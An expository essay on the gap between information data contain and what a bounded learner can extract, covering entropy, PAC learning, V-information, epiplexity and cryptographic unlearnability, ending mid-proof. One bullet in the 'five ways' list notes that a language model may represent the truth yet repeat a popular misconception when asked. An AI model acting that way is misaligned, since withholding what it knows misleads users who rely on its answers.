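# Information in Data and What a Learner Can Extract from It

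## What it means for data to contain information

Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much information one thing contains about another by how much knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Medical records contain information about a disease if reading them helps someone guess more accurately who has it. Shannon's measure assumes a reader who draws every conclusion the data permit, however long that takes. Real readers, human or machine, have limited time, so a dataset can contain everything needed to answer a question even though nobody can work out the answer. Cryptographers, learning theorists and logicians have each had to deal with this gap between what data contain and what a reader can extract, and people who train AI systems on human data and human feedback now face it too.

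The number 3233 is the product of two primes, 53 and 61. Every whole number greater than 1 has only one prime factorization, so anyone who knows 3233 has, in Shannon's sense, all the information about its factors. Finding them takes a few minutes with a pencil, because 53 is only the sixteenth prime to try.

A 600-digit number that is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each also fully determines its factors, so the uncertainty is again zero. But nobody has published a practical way to find them. RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, depends on this difficulty because the long number is public and whoever has the two primes can read the messages. The largest number from the public RSA challenge list that anyone has factored has 270 digits. An Anthropic researcher factored it in September 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors,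 as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 617-digit number would take about 35 billion times as much work, extrapolating from the best published method.

The word "published" is needed because researchers may know of methods they have not disclosed. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they were consulting the US government on what to disclose and when. It is a theorem that the number determines its factors, but the claim that a problem is hard is usually a conjecture, based on many people's failure to find a fast method.

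### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon's basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about something before one learns it. If Y can take various values y with probabilities p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, because one can mostly guess the result. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

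I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose a friend picks two different primes at random from the 21 two-digit primes and announces their product. There are 210 equally likely pairs, so the entropy of the pair is log₂ 210, or 7.71 bits. Each product comes from exactly one pair, so the conditional entropy of the pair given the product is zero, and the mutual information between them is the full 7.71 bits. Now suppose the friend announces only the last digit of the product. A last digit of 3, for example, leaves 55 possible pairs. Averaged over the four possible last digits, 5.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the last digit carries about 2 bits of information about the pair.

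This calculation does not depend on how hard factoring is. With 300-digit primes, the entropy of the pair would be nearly two thousand bits, and the conditional entropy given the product would still be exactly zero.

The last digit illustrates a general law, the data processing inequality. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the standard form: if X influences Y, and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Anyone who has Y could do the processing without knowing X, so Z gives them no further information about X. Processing can discard information, as the friend did by keeping only one digit, but it can never add any.

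By Shannon's measure, much of what people use computers and brains for adds no information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with RSA encryption. An observer with unlimited computing power and the public key can work out the readable message from the encrypted one and vice versa. The two versions therefore have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, such as whether the message orders an attack, so decryption adds no information. Multiplying two numbers on a calculator adds none either, since the inputs already determine the product. The same is true of proving a theorem, because the theorem was already certain given the axioms, and learning something of probability one yields −log₂ 1, or zero bits.

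Measuring information with programs instead of probabilities doesn't help by itself. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of the digits of π, which look random but contain only a few bits because a short program can print them forever. But Kolmogorov's measure sets no limit on how long the program runs. A few lines of code can eventually factor a 600-digit number by trying every possible divisor, so by this measure too, the factors add almost no information to the number.

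The inequality is true and sets a useful upper limit. Zenil and colleagues point out that how much a person or program can extract within that limit depends on how the information is represented and how one searches. The part that a given class of observers can extract is usable information, which newer measures such as predictive V-information and epiplexity attempt to quantify.

### Enough examples, and enough time

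A learner is a procedure that takes examples with their correct labels and returns a rule for labelling new cases. A bank's learner might take records of past borrowers, labelled by whether they defaulted, and return a rule for predicting whether an applicant will default. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner chooses from.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the standard theory in 1984. It goes by the name of probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning, because it tolerates two kinds of failure. The rule may be wrong on a small fraction ε of new cases (hence "approximately"), and with a small probability δ the examples may be so unrepresentative that the learner ends up with a worse rule than that (hence "probably"). The number of examples the learner needs is the sample complexity. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational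 Complexity*, presents the central theorem for a finite class with |H| rules, one of which is correct. It is enough to have

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all of them will then be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

In this proof, a rule is bad if its error rate is above ε. The chance that a particular bad rule labels one random example correctly is below 1 − ε, so the chance that it labels all m independent examples correctly is below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them labels all m examples correctly is below |H|(1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

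Because m grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, a fairly small number of examples can be enough even for a very large class. Suppose a class has 2¹⁰⁰ rules, and one accepts an error rate of 1 percent and a 1 percent risk of an unrepresentative sample. Then 7,392 examples suffice. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding a rule that fits them. Testing all 2¹⁰⁰ rules at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Many classes have shortcuts. For example, a straight line can be fitted by calculating its slope and intercept directly from the data. The sample complexity doesn't determine whether a class has a shortcut, or how long the learner must run to find a rule.

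Complexity theorists describe running time by how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n² steps. Factoring an n-digit number by the best published method takes roughly 2 raised to the power n^(1/3) steps, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a learner is efficient if it runs in polynomial time.

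This is a rough guide to what is practical. Aaronson admits that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at any realistic size, but defends the convention by arguing that such cases rarely come up. A related case did in November 2026, when Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, a family of schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack's running time grows far more slowly than that of earlier attacks, but it needs vastly more computation than they do against the standards in use, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers. A theorem about how a running time grows may leave open whether the computation is feasible at a given size.

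Two ideas from cryptography give reason to think that some classes have no shortcut. A one-way function can be computed efficiently, but no efficient algorithm can take a typical output and find an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the output still has at most 128 bits of entropy, by the data processing inequality. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but to every efficient observer the output looks like a million random bits.

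The same idea extends to functions. Suppose a secret seed selects a function whose values look random to any efficient observer, and a learner sees those values at many random points. By Valiant's theorem, enough examples determine the function. But as Aaronson explains, a learner that could efficiently predict further values could also distinguish the function from a truly random one, which by assumption no efficient algorithm can do. So if pseudorandom generators exist, there are functions that no efficient learner can learn from any amount of data. Their existence is unproven, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

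### The scandal of deduction

Logicians reached the same difficulty by a different route. On the classical account of meaning, a statement carries more information the more possibilities it excludes. A logical truth excludes none, so it carries zero information. A conclusion follows from its premises exactly when "if the premises, then the conclusion" is a logical truth, so on this account no valid argument can tell anyone anything new. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in a 1973 passage that D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) quote in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*. Hintikka argued that deduction must inform us in some sense, "for what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?"

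One reply, from the philosopher Carl Hempel, was that theorems are new only psychologically, in that they make us notice what we had already accepted. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation one could simply see that a conclusion follows. The truth table is such a notation for arguments built from "and", "or" and "not". It lists every combination of true and false for the elementary statements. With 100 elementary statements it has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, too many for any person or physical computer to check, so calling the novelty "psychological" understates the difficulty.

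Hintikka's solution distinguished depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which some deductions increase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014), however, no inference in the logic of "and", "or" and "not" increases surface information, and many other inferences don't either. Yet most complexity theorists believe that no efficient method can decide all inferences even in that simple logic. D'Agostino and Floridi instead rank these inferences by how far they depend on temporary assumptions that the premises don't contain, such as supposing first that a statement is true and then that it is false. Each level of their hierarchy has a polynomial-time decision method, and the computation required grows from level to level. This account seems better because it ties how informative a deduction is to how much computation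 it takes.

Formal theories of knowledge face a similar puzzle, called the problem of logical omniscience. In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic and has seen a 600-digit number would therefore know its factors. Aaronson discusses a smaller example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can soon confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but they get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. It is unclear whether such a person knows the factors.

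Aaronson suggests describing a person's knowledge by which whole families of questions they can answer in a reasonable time, rather than as a list of facts. This resolves the puzzle about 1591, because someone can have a fast method for checking products and none for factoring. It also explains why mathematicians in 2011 would say they knew the prime 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 but not "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1", although that phrase also specifies exactly one number. They had a fast way to write out the digits of 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 but not of the next prime.

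Aaronson also recognizes limits to this approach. One question can belong to several families, so asking whether 432,150 is composite is hard as a question about large numbers in general but trivial as one about numbers ending in 0. And a single finite problem, such as perfect play in ordinary chess, counts as "constant time" however infeasible it is in practice. He concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the omniscience problem, though it handles the limiting case in which the questions grow without bound. Similarly, there is no sharp general line between what a dataset makes available and what it merely implies, so a claim that information is available has to specify the learner and how much computation it needs to extract that information.

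### Five ways to end up without the answer

When a learner has gone through the data and still can't answer a question, the failure can have any of five causes. They look alike from the outside, and a remedy for one often doesn't work for another.

- The information is absent: the data leave the answer as uncertain as it was before. Past draws of a fair lottery contain nothing about the next one, and no computer will change that.
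- The answer is underdetermined: the data fit it and a rival equally well. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "emeralds are green" and also, in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example, "emeralds are green until a certain future date and blue afterwards". Valiant's theorem gives no protection here, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.
- The answer is computationally hidden: the data determine it, but under a stated assumption no efficient algorithm can recover it. If RSA is secure, an archive of intercepted messages is in this position for anyone without the key.
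- The training method misses it: some efficient algorithm would find the answer in these data, but the one in use does not. Elementary algebra quickly recovers a parity rule (whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd or even) from error-free examples, while a neural network trained on the same examples can go on guessing at chance.
- The model has learned the answer but doesn't report it. A language model trained to reproduce what people write may represent the truth about a popular misconception and still, when someone asks, repeat the misconception.

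## Measures of information that depend on computing power

A measure of usable information has to account for the reader as well as the data. Predictive V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much the data help a limited predictor answer a particular question. Epiplexity, from January 2026, measures how much structure a limited observer can learn from a dataset without a question chosen in advance.

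### Predictive V-information

One can think of entropy as the best average score in a forecasting game. A forecaster gives a probability to every possible value of Y and is scored by the log loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the value that occurs. The log loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 50 percent, and 6.6 bits if it was 1 percent. The entropy H(Y) is the lowest average log loss that anyone can achieve without seeing any data, and H(Y|X) is the lowest average after seeing X.

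Xu and colleagues keep the game but restrict who may play. They fix a set V of allowed predictors, the predictive family. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability distribution f[x] over the values of Y. It can also make a forecast from no input, written ∅. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can reach or approach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

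V-information is the amount by which this loss drops when the predictors receive X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V has to meet only one condition: if one of its predictors can output a certain distribution, V must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution whatever the input. A player can then always ignore X, so V-information is never negative. When V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. When V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information becomes the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

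An encrypted order shows the effect of the restriction. A general orders either "attack" or "wait", with equal probability. For each message, the recipient creates a new pair of keys, broadcasts the public key for encrypting the message and keeps the private key for decrypting it. The general's staff add random padding to the order and encrypt it with the public key. Without the padding, an eavesdropper could encrypt both possible orders and see which result matched the encrypted order. The eavesdropper's data X are the public key and the encrypted order.

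With unlimited time, the eavesdropper could work out the private key and read the order, so H(Y|X) is zero and X carries one bit of mutual information about Y. If V contains every predictor that runs in polynomial time and the encryption is secure, no predictor in V does noticeably better than 50-50. The conditional V-entropy therefore stays at about 1 bit, and the V-information is almost zero. After decryption, the data are the order itself. V contains a predictor that reads the order and gives it a probability of 1, so the loss falls to zero and the V-information is one bit. If a weak cipher let the best predictor in V guess right 60 percent of the time, the V-information would be 0.03 bits.

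Decryption can add usable information without adding any mutual information. The data processing inequality doesn't hold for V-information, because a limited reader may benefit from processing it couldn't do itself. Early layers of a neural network help in the same way when they turn pixels into features that later layers can use. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. A logistic regression on the two bits can do no better than predicting 50-50, so the V-information for that family is zero. Adding the product of the two bits as a third input lets logistic regression predict the label perfectly.

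Unlike mutual information, V-information can differ depending on which variable is used to predict the other. If V is the set of polynomial-time predictors, two large primes carry full information about their product, but the product may carry almost none about the primes. Xu and colleagues note that some methods for telling causes from effects rely on a similar asymmetry, since it is usually easier to predict an effect from its cause than the reverse.

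V-information also has a practical advantage. Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate from samples when the data have many dimensions. To estimate V-information, one fits the best predictor in V to N examples, once with the inputs and once without, and subtracts the average losses. Xu and colleagues prove that if the logarithms of the predicted probabilities always lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most

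4R_N + 2B √(2 log(1/δ)/N).

Here R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, a measure of how well its predictors can fit random noise in N examples. For many families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound. A very flexible family needs more data because its predictors can fit chance patterns in the sample.

The theorem covers only sampling error. It assumes one has found the best predictor in V, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks. If training gets stuck at chance performance, the estimate will be close to zero however large the true V-information is.

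The definition has a related weakness. V limits how long a predictor may run but not how long it takes to find one, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. This is why the recipient in the example needed fresh keys. If the recipient reused one key pair for years, the family of polynomial-time predictors would include one with that private key built in. The encrypted orders would then carry a full bit of V-information, even though the eavesdropper would have no way to find that predictor.

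### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

V-information also requires a specific target to predict. People who assemble training text for a language model don't know most of the questions that users will ask it, so they want to measure how much a model can learn from the text in general. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for this purpose. They start from the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data gives the shortest total description, counting both the explanation and the details it leaves open.

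A two-part code first sends a program that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, then sends the actual dataset, encoded using those probabilities. A dataset of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so more likely datasets take fewer bits. A longer program shortens the whole message only if it shortens the second part by more than its own extra length.

The new element is a time limit T. A program P qualifies only if, within T steps, it can calculate the probability of any given dataset and can also draw random datasets with those probabilities. Let P* be the qualifying program that minimizes

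|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the whole dataset, treated as random. If several programs tie, the shortest wins. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term for the same program, the expected log loss that remains.

A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have little of either. Suppose instead that a dataset has a million records, each with 100 random bits and a one-bit label that a cipher computes from those bits, using the same secret 128-bit key for every record. A program that treats every bit as a coin toss has a loss of 101 million bits. A program that contains the cipher and the key might be 10,000 bits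 longer, but it predicts every label, which reduces the loss by a million bits. If no efficient program can predict the labels without containing the key, the epiplexity is roughly 10,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is roughly 100 million bits.

Allowing more time cannot increase the total, since every program that qualified before still qualifies, but either part on its own can go up or down. In a conditional version, the program also receives other data that does not count toward the total. *Financial Epiplexity*, a 2026 paper that applies the measure to markets, describes a simulator that generates financial crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from the simulator's output, but the output's epiplexity may fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code.

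### Random-looking data and hidden structure

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into n bits, and no efficient test can distinguish the output from coin tosses with an advantage of more than ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial time limits, the output's time-bounded entropy is between n − 2 − nε and n + c, and its epiplexity is at most c + nε, for some constant c. For a million bits of output and an ε of one in a billion, the bounds give almost a million bits of apparent randomness and almost no structure, however short the seed.

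The proof turns any good predictor into a test. Suppose an efficient program P gives some strings a probability at least 2^t times the coin-toss value of 2⁻ⁿ. Probabilities add up to 1, so there can be at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Checking whether a string is one of them is an efficient test, so the generator's output can pass it with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding up these bounds for t from 1 to n shows that P saves, on average, at most about 1 + nε bits compared with treating the output as coin tosses. The coin-toss program needs a total of only n + c bits for the program and the encoded data, so any program that matches or beats that total can be at most about c + 1 + nε bits long.

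The generator itself doesn't count as a good model of its output, even though it is short and fast and anyone can sample from it by choosing a random seed. The definition also requires the program to calculate the probability of a given string, which means finding out whether any seed produces it.

So some data have a lot of time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. It is harder to prove that any data have a lot of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, there are random variables on n bits whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. In their construction, which resembles the records above, a data point consists of m random bits x followed by the value at x of a pseudorandom function with a secret m-bit key. A program that stores the key needs about 2m bits in total, m for the key and m for x. If a program did as well without storing the key, for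 more than a negligible fraction of keys, it could be used to distinguish the function efficiently from a random one. There are only about 2m programs of at most log₂ m bits, so even together they can do as well for only a negligible fraction of keys. For some key, therefore, the best program is longer than log₂ m bits.

This guarantee is very weak, since the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. It is weak because the proof assumes only that every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one smaller than one over any fixed power of m, and this rules out only a polynomial number of programs. If the advantage were assumed to shrink exponentially, the same counting would rule out much longer programs. The proof also doesn't identify which key is hard.

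A more serious difficulty is that the structure in this example is a secret key. Finzi and colleagues describe epiplexity as what a bounded observer can learn from data, but no efficient learner could recover this key, or anything that would work in its place, from any number of examples. The formal definition counts the length of P* and the computation needed to run it, but not the computation needed to find it. Data can therefore have high epiplexity under this definition even if their structure is hidden from every efficient learner. Finzi and colleagues' neural-network estimates avoid this problem because they count training as part of the running time.

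Older measures draw similar distinctions for observers with unlimited time. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel proposed in 1988, also splits the shortest description of a string into a model and leftover randomness and takes the length of the model. Because it sets no time limit, it treats a pseudorandom string as the output of a short program. It is also impossible to prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds some fixed bound, often no more than a few thousand bits. Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit makes the measure useless, because one short program that runs any other program and stops it after a deadline can then serve as the model for every string, with all the content moved into the other part of the description. Charles Bennett's logical depth, also from 1988, is the number of steps a nearly shortest program takes to produce a string, so it measures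 computing time, whereas epiplexity measures program length. Pseudoentropy, from cryptography, does limit the observer. A source has high pseudoentropy if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source with high Shannon entropy. It is closely related to time-bounded entropy but includes no counterpart to epiplexity.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search through neural networks. They measure how much a network has learned by estimating how many bits it would take to describe the training that produced it. Counting the network's weights would greatly overstate what it has learned, since a huge network that has seen only ten examples still has all its weights.

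The simpler method, prequential coding, uses the loss curve. Let P_i be the network just before it trains on the item Z_i, and let P_M be the final network. The estimate is

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)],

which is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls at once, so both give small areas. The reasoning is that the sum of the losses during training is the length of a code for the data and the network together, and subtracting the cost of the data under the final network should leave the cost of the network. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a heuristic. Both quantities are upper bounds on ideal code lengths, and a difference between two upper bounds needn't be a bound on anything.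 The identity behind the subtraction also fails once there is a time limit.

Requential coding gives an actual code for a network. It uses two networks, a teacher that trains on real data and a student that trains on samples from the teacher. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of the untrained student and the same stream of random numbers. At each step the student generates a numbered list of candidate samples. The sender, who has the teacher, picks one so that the picks follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its number. The receiver looks up that sample in the same list and performs the same training step, so the two students stay identical. Each step takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which is the extra log loss from using the student's probabilities on the teacher's samples. Where the teacher's and student's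 probabilities agree, a step takes almost no bits, however random the data are.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) tested the method on networks with 100 million parameters that had trained on 2 billion tokens. Per token, its code was between one and two orders of magnitude shorter than a full prequential code, which also has to encode the exact training data. At a fixed loss, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones, so the measure doesn't just count parameters. One limitation is that the code only gets longer as training continues, even if the student forgets some of what it learned earlier.

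To estimate epiplexity for a given computing budget, Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and keep the combination with the shortest total description length. The prequential estimate is usually several times the requential one, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a signal that is quick to compute and can be optimized directly on each batch during training, and proposes a formula to use instead.

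### Computation, order and emergent patterns

The first experiments concern information that seems to come from computation alone. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess without human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. By Shannon's measure or Kolmogorov's, self-play could have added almost no information beyond what was already in the rules and the training program.

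Finzi and colleagues study a simpler case, the elementary cellular automaton. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell repeatedly takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Each rule is a table of eight new values, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row. Rule 15 produces regular patterns. The networks quickly learned to predict it, and the estimated time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both small. With rule 30, the loss hardly moved, so the output had close to the maximum time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules produced order, noise, and a mixture of noise and learnable structure, although their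 programs were almost the same length and ran for the same time.

These results describe transformers trained in a particular way and are not values of the formal definition. Running any of the rules for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 48 × 64, or 3,072, table look-ups, so a short program can predict every row exactly and almost instantly. By the definition, all three datasets therefore have almost no time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity, given the starting rows, at any realistic time limit. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one architecture and training method among their sources of error and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but here they are not. The definition allows a different restriction on the programs in place of the time limit, and "whatever this kind of network can reach by training" seems a better description of the observer in these experiments.

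The order of the data also matters. In Shannon's theory, learning X and then Y conveys as much information as learning Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for time-bounded entropy if one-way permutations exist, meaning one-way functions that rearrange the n-bit strings. Let X be random and let Y be the output of such a function applied to X. Each looks random on its own, and anyone with X can calculate Y with zero log loss. Anyone who starts with Y has to invert the function, and an efficient predictor gives the correct X only a negligible probability on average. The total time-bounded entropy is therefore larger when Y comes first, by more than any fixed multiple of log n. In an experiment with eight steps of rule 30, which is believed to be hard to reverse, a transformer reached the Shannon entropy in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse.

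They then trained models on chess games from Lichess, one set on the moves followed by the final position and another on the final position followed by the moves. The final position follows mechanically from the moves, but recovering the moves from the position requires guessing how the game went. With enough computing power, the order that put the position first had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With little computing power the difference disappeared, probably because the models had learned only surface statistics that both orders share.

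A third group of experiments tests whether a model can learn more than the process that produced its data contains. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. In one experiment, models were trained on the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the best possible value. The computing power needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and estimated epiplexity also rose. In another experiment, the data were sequences of eight symbols with random transition probabilities, and the models were given only part of the table of probabilities. They learned to use that part and infer the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the data did no inference. Epiplexity was higher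 when part of the table was missing than when the models had all of it or none.

More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide, and a model can make rough predictions by learning the types of pattern and what happens when they meet. A model with enough computing power can simulate the rule instead, which takes a shorter program. Finzi and colleagues compared transformers that predicted the row after 64 steps directly with transformers that first wrote out intermediate rows, four steps apart. At small compute budgets the direct models did better, and their epiplexity grew with the budget. Beyond a threshold the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and total code length and epiplexity both dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual for natural data, where a simple underlying program, if there is one,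 would take far too long to run.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grayscale images, using models of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. In all three, epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity because over 99 percent of their information was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues later also ranked text above images, with random strings and repetitive strings far below both.

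For larger datasets, one can use published scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. In these laws the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants for each kind of data. From this Finzi and colleagues derive the prequential estimate for a dataset of N tokens when computing power is unlimited:

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · N^(1−β).

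For language, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion tokens. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, β is 0.399 and D₀ is 1.95 million tokens. With these values, a trillion language tokens would contain about 90 billion bits of epiplexity, and a trillion image tokens would contain about 5 billion. Finzi and colleagues also rank language first in their own comparison, which uses a budget of 10²⁵ operations.

The estimate for images depends heavily on how they are encoded. If a separate network first converts each image into a grid of 32 × 32 codes, the same formula gives about 14 billion bits per trillion tokens, nearly three times as much as for raw pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the codes let a model concentrate on what the image shows. These estimates compare images with text per token, but a pixel and a token of text are not obviously equal amounts of material.

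### How much the numbers depend on choices

Both measures depend on the observer as well as the data, so a value for one observer may not hold for another. In the two-bit example above, the V-information is zero for one kind of regression and a full bit for a slightly larger family of models. Researchers who train a small classifier, or probe, on a network's internal state also have to choose a family. With epiplexity, the time limit determines whether a model has to learn patterns or can run a simulation.

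Estimated epiplexity also depends on how well the network learns. The prequential estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, so a badly tuned network that takes longer to reach the same final loss has a larger area and appears to have learned more. Finzi and colleagues tune their networks carefully for this reason. They argue that the remaining errors are unlikely to change the ranking of datasets whose epiplexities are far apart, which is plausible when the networks and the kinds of data are similar.

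The split between the two parts is also less well determined than their total. The definition allows a program that starts with an untrained network, predicts each item in the dataset and trains on it before predicting the next. This program is short because it contains training instructions but no trained weights, and its log loss is the whole area under the training curve. When the training set is as large as the dataset, the prequential method gives exactly the same total for a program that stores the trained network. But the bits that describe the stored network count as epiplexity, while almost the same bits count as entropy in the program that trains as it predicts. The definition breaks ties in favor of the shorter program, which is the one that trains as it predicts. Requential coding can favor the stored network instead, because it describes that network in fewer bits. Even so, two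 programs with nearly equal totals can differ greatly in how much of the data they count as structure.

Finzi and colleagues describe their results by saying that computation creates information. That description is compatible with the view of Zenil and colleagues that processing only makes existing information accessible, because neither V-information nor epiplexity is mutual information.

### Does more structure make data more useful?

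Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in bits, regardless of what the structure is about. A model could learn a lot from chess games that doesn't help it translate French. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any given task. They hypothesize that more structure makes it more likely that some of it will be reusable.

The evidence so far modestly supports this. When Finzi and colleagues trained their chess models further on new tasks, the models that had seen the final position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. They also reanalyzed Adaptive Data Optimization, an existing method for choosing training text, and found that it had raised both epiplexity and performance on other tasks, though its designers had aimed at neither.

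Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the hypothesis more directly. They trained separate models on the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text, and compared each part's estimated epiplexity with the average score on seven tasks of the model trained on it. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points its p-value was 0.05. They also found that training on the Pile's largest part alone beat ADO, which makes the Pile a poor dataset for comparing selection methods and weakens the earlier evidence from ADO.

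On a more balanced collection, Su and colleagues used predicted gains in epiplexity to decide which text to train on next, though they were maximizing a proxy for epiplexity. Models with 124 million parameters averaged 39.5 percent on ten tasks, compared with 39.4 percent for ADO and 38.7 percent with no selection. With 1.3 billion parameters, the averages were 43.3, 42.8 and 42.2 percent. The advantage over ADO is negligible at the smaller size and small at the larger one.

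They also trained a text generator with epiplexity as its reward and used the output as extra training data for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But training on text from an unmodified copy of GPT-2 raised it to 76.0, so most of the improvement came from the additional training rather than the reward.

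## Patterns that enough data determine but no efficient algorithm can find

If a transformer finds no pattern in a dataset, some other kind of learner still might. But several theorems rule out every efficient learner, most of them by showing that a successful learner would also break a cipher.

### From a cipher to an unlearnable rule

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each secret key, that are quick to compute with the key but look random to any efficient observer without it, even at inputs the observer chooses. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) showed how to build such a family from any pseudorandom generator.

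Suppose the keys and inputs both have 128 bits and each value is a single bit. The hypothesis class then has 2¹²⁸ rules, one per key, and by Valiant's theorem 9,333 examples are enough for 99 percent accuracy with 99 percent confidence. If an efficient learner could reach that accuracy, a tester could use it to attack the function. The tester has a sealed box that contains either a function from the family, with a random key, or a function whose values really did come from coin tosses. The test has three steps:

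1. Feed the box 9,333 random inputs and record its answers.
2. Run the learner on these examples to get a predictor.
3. Feed the box one more random input and check whether the predictor agrees with it.

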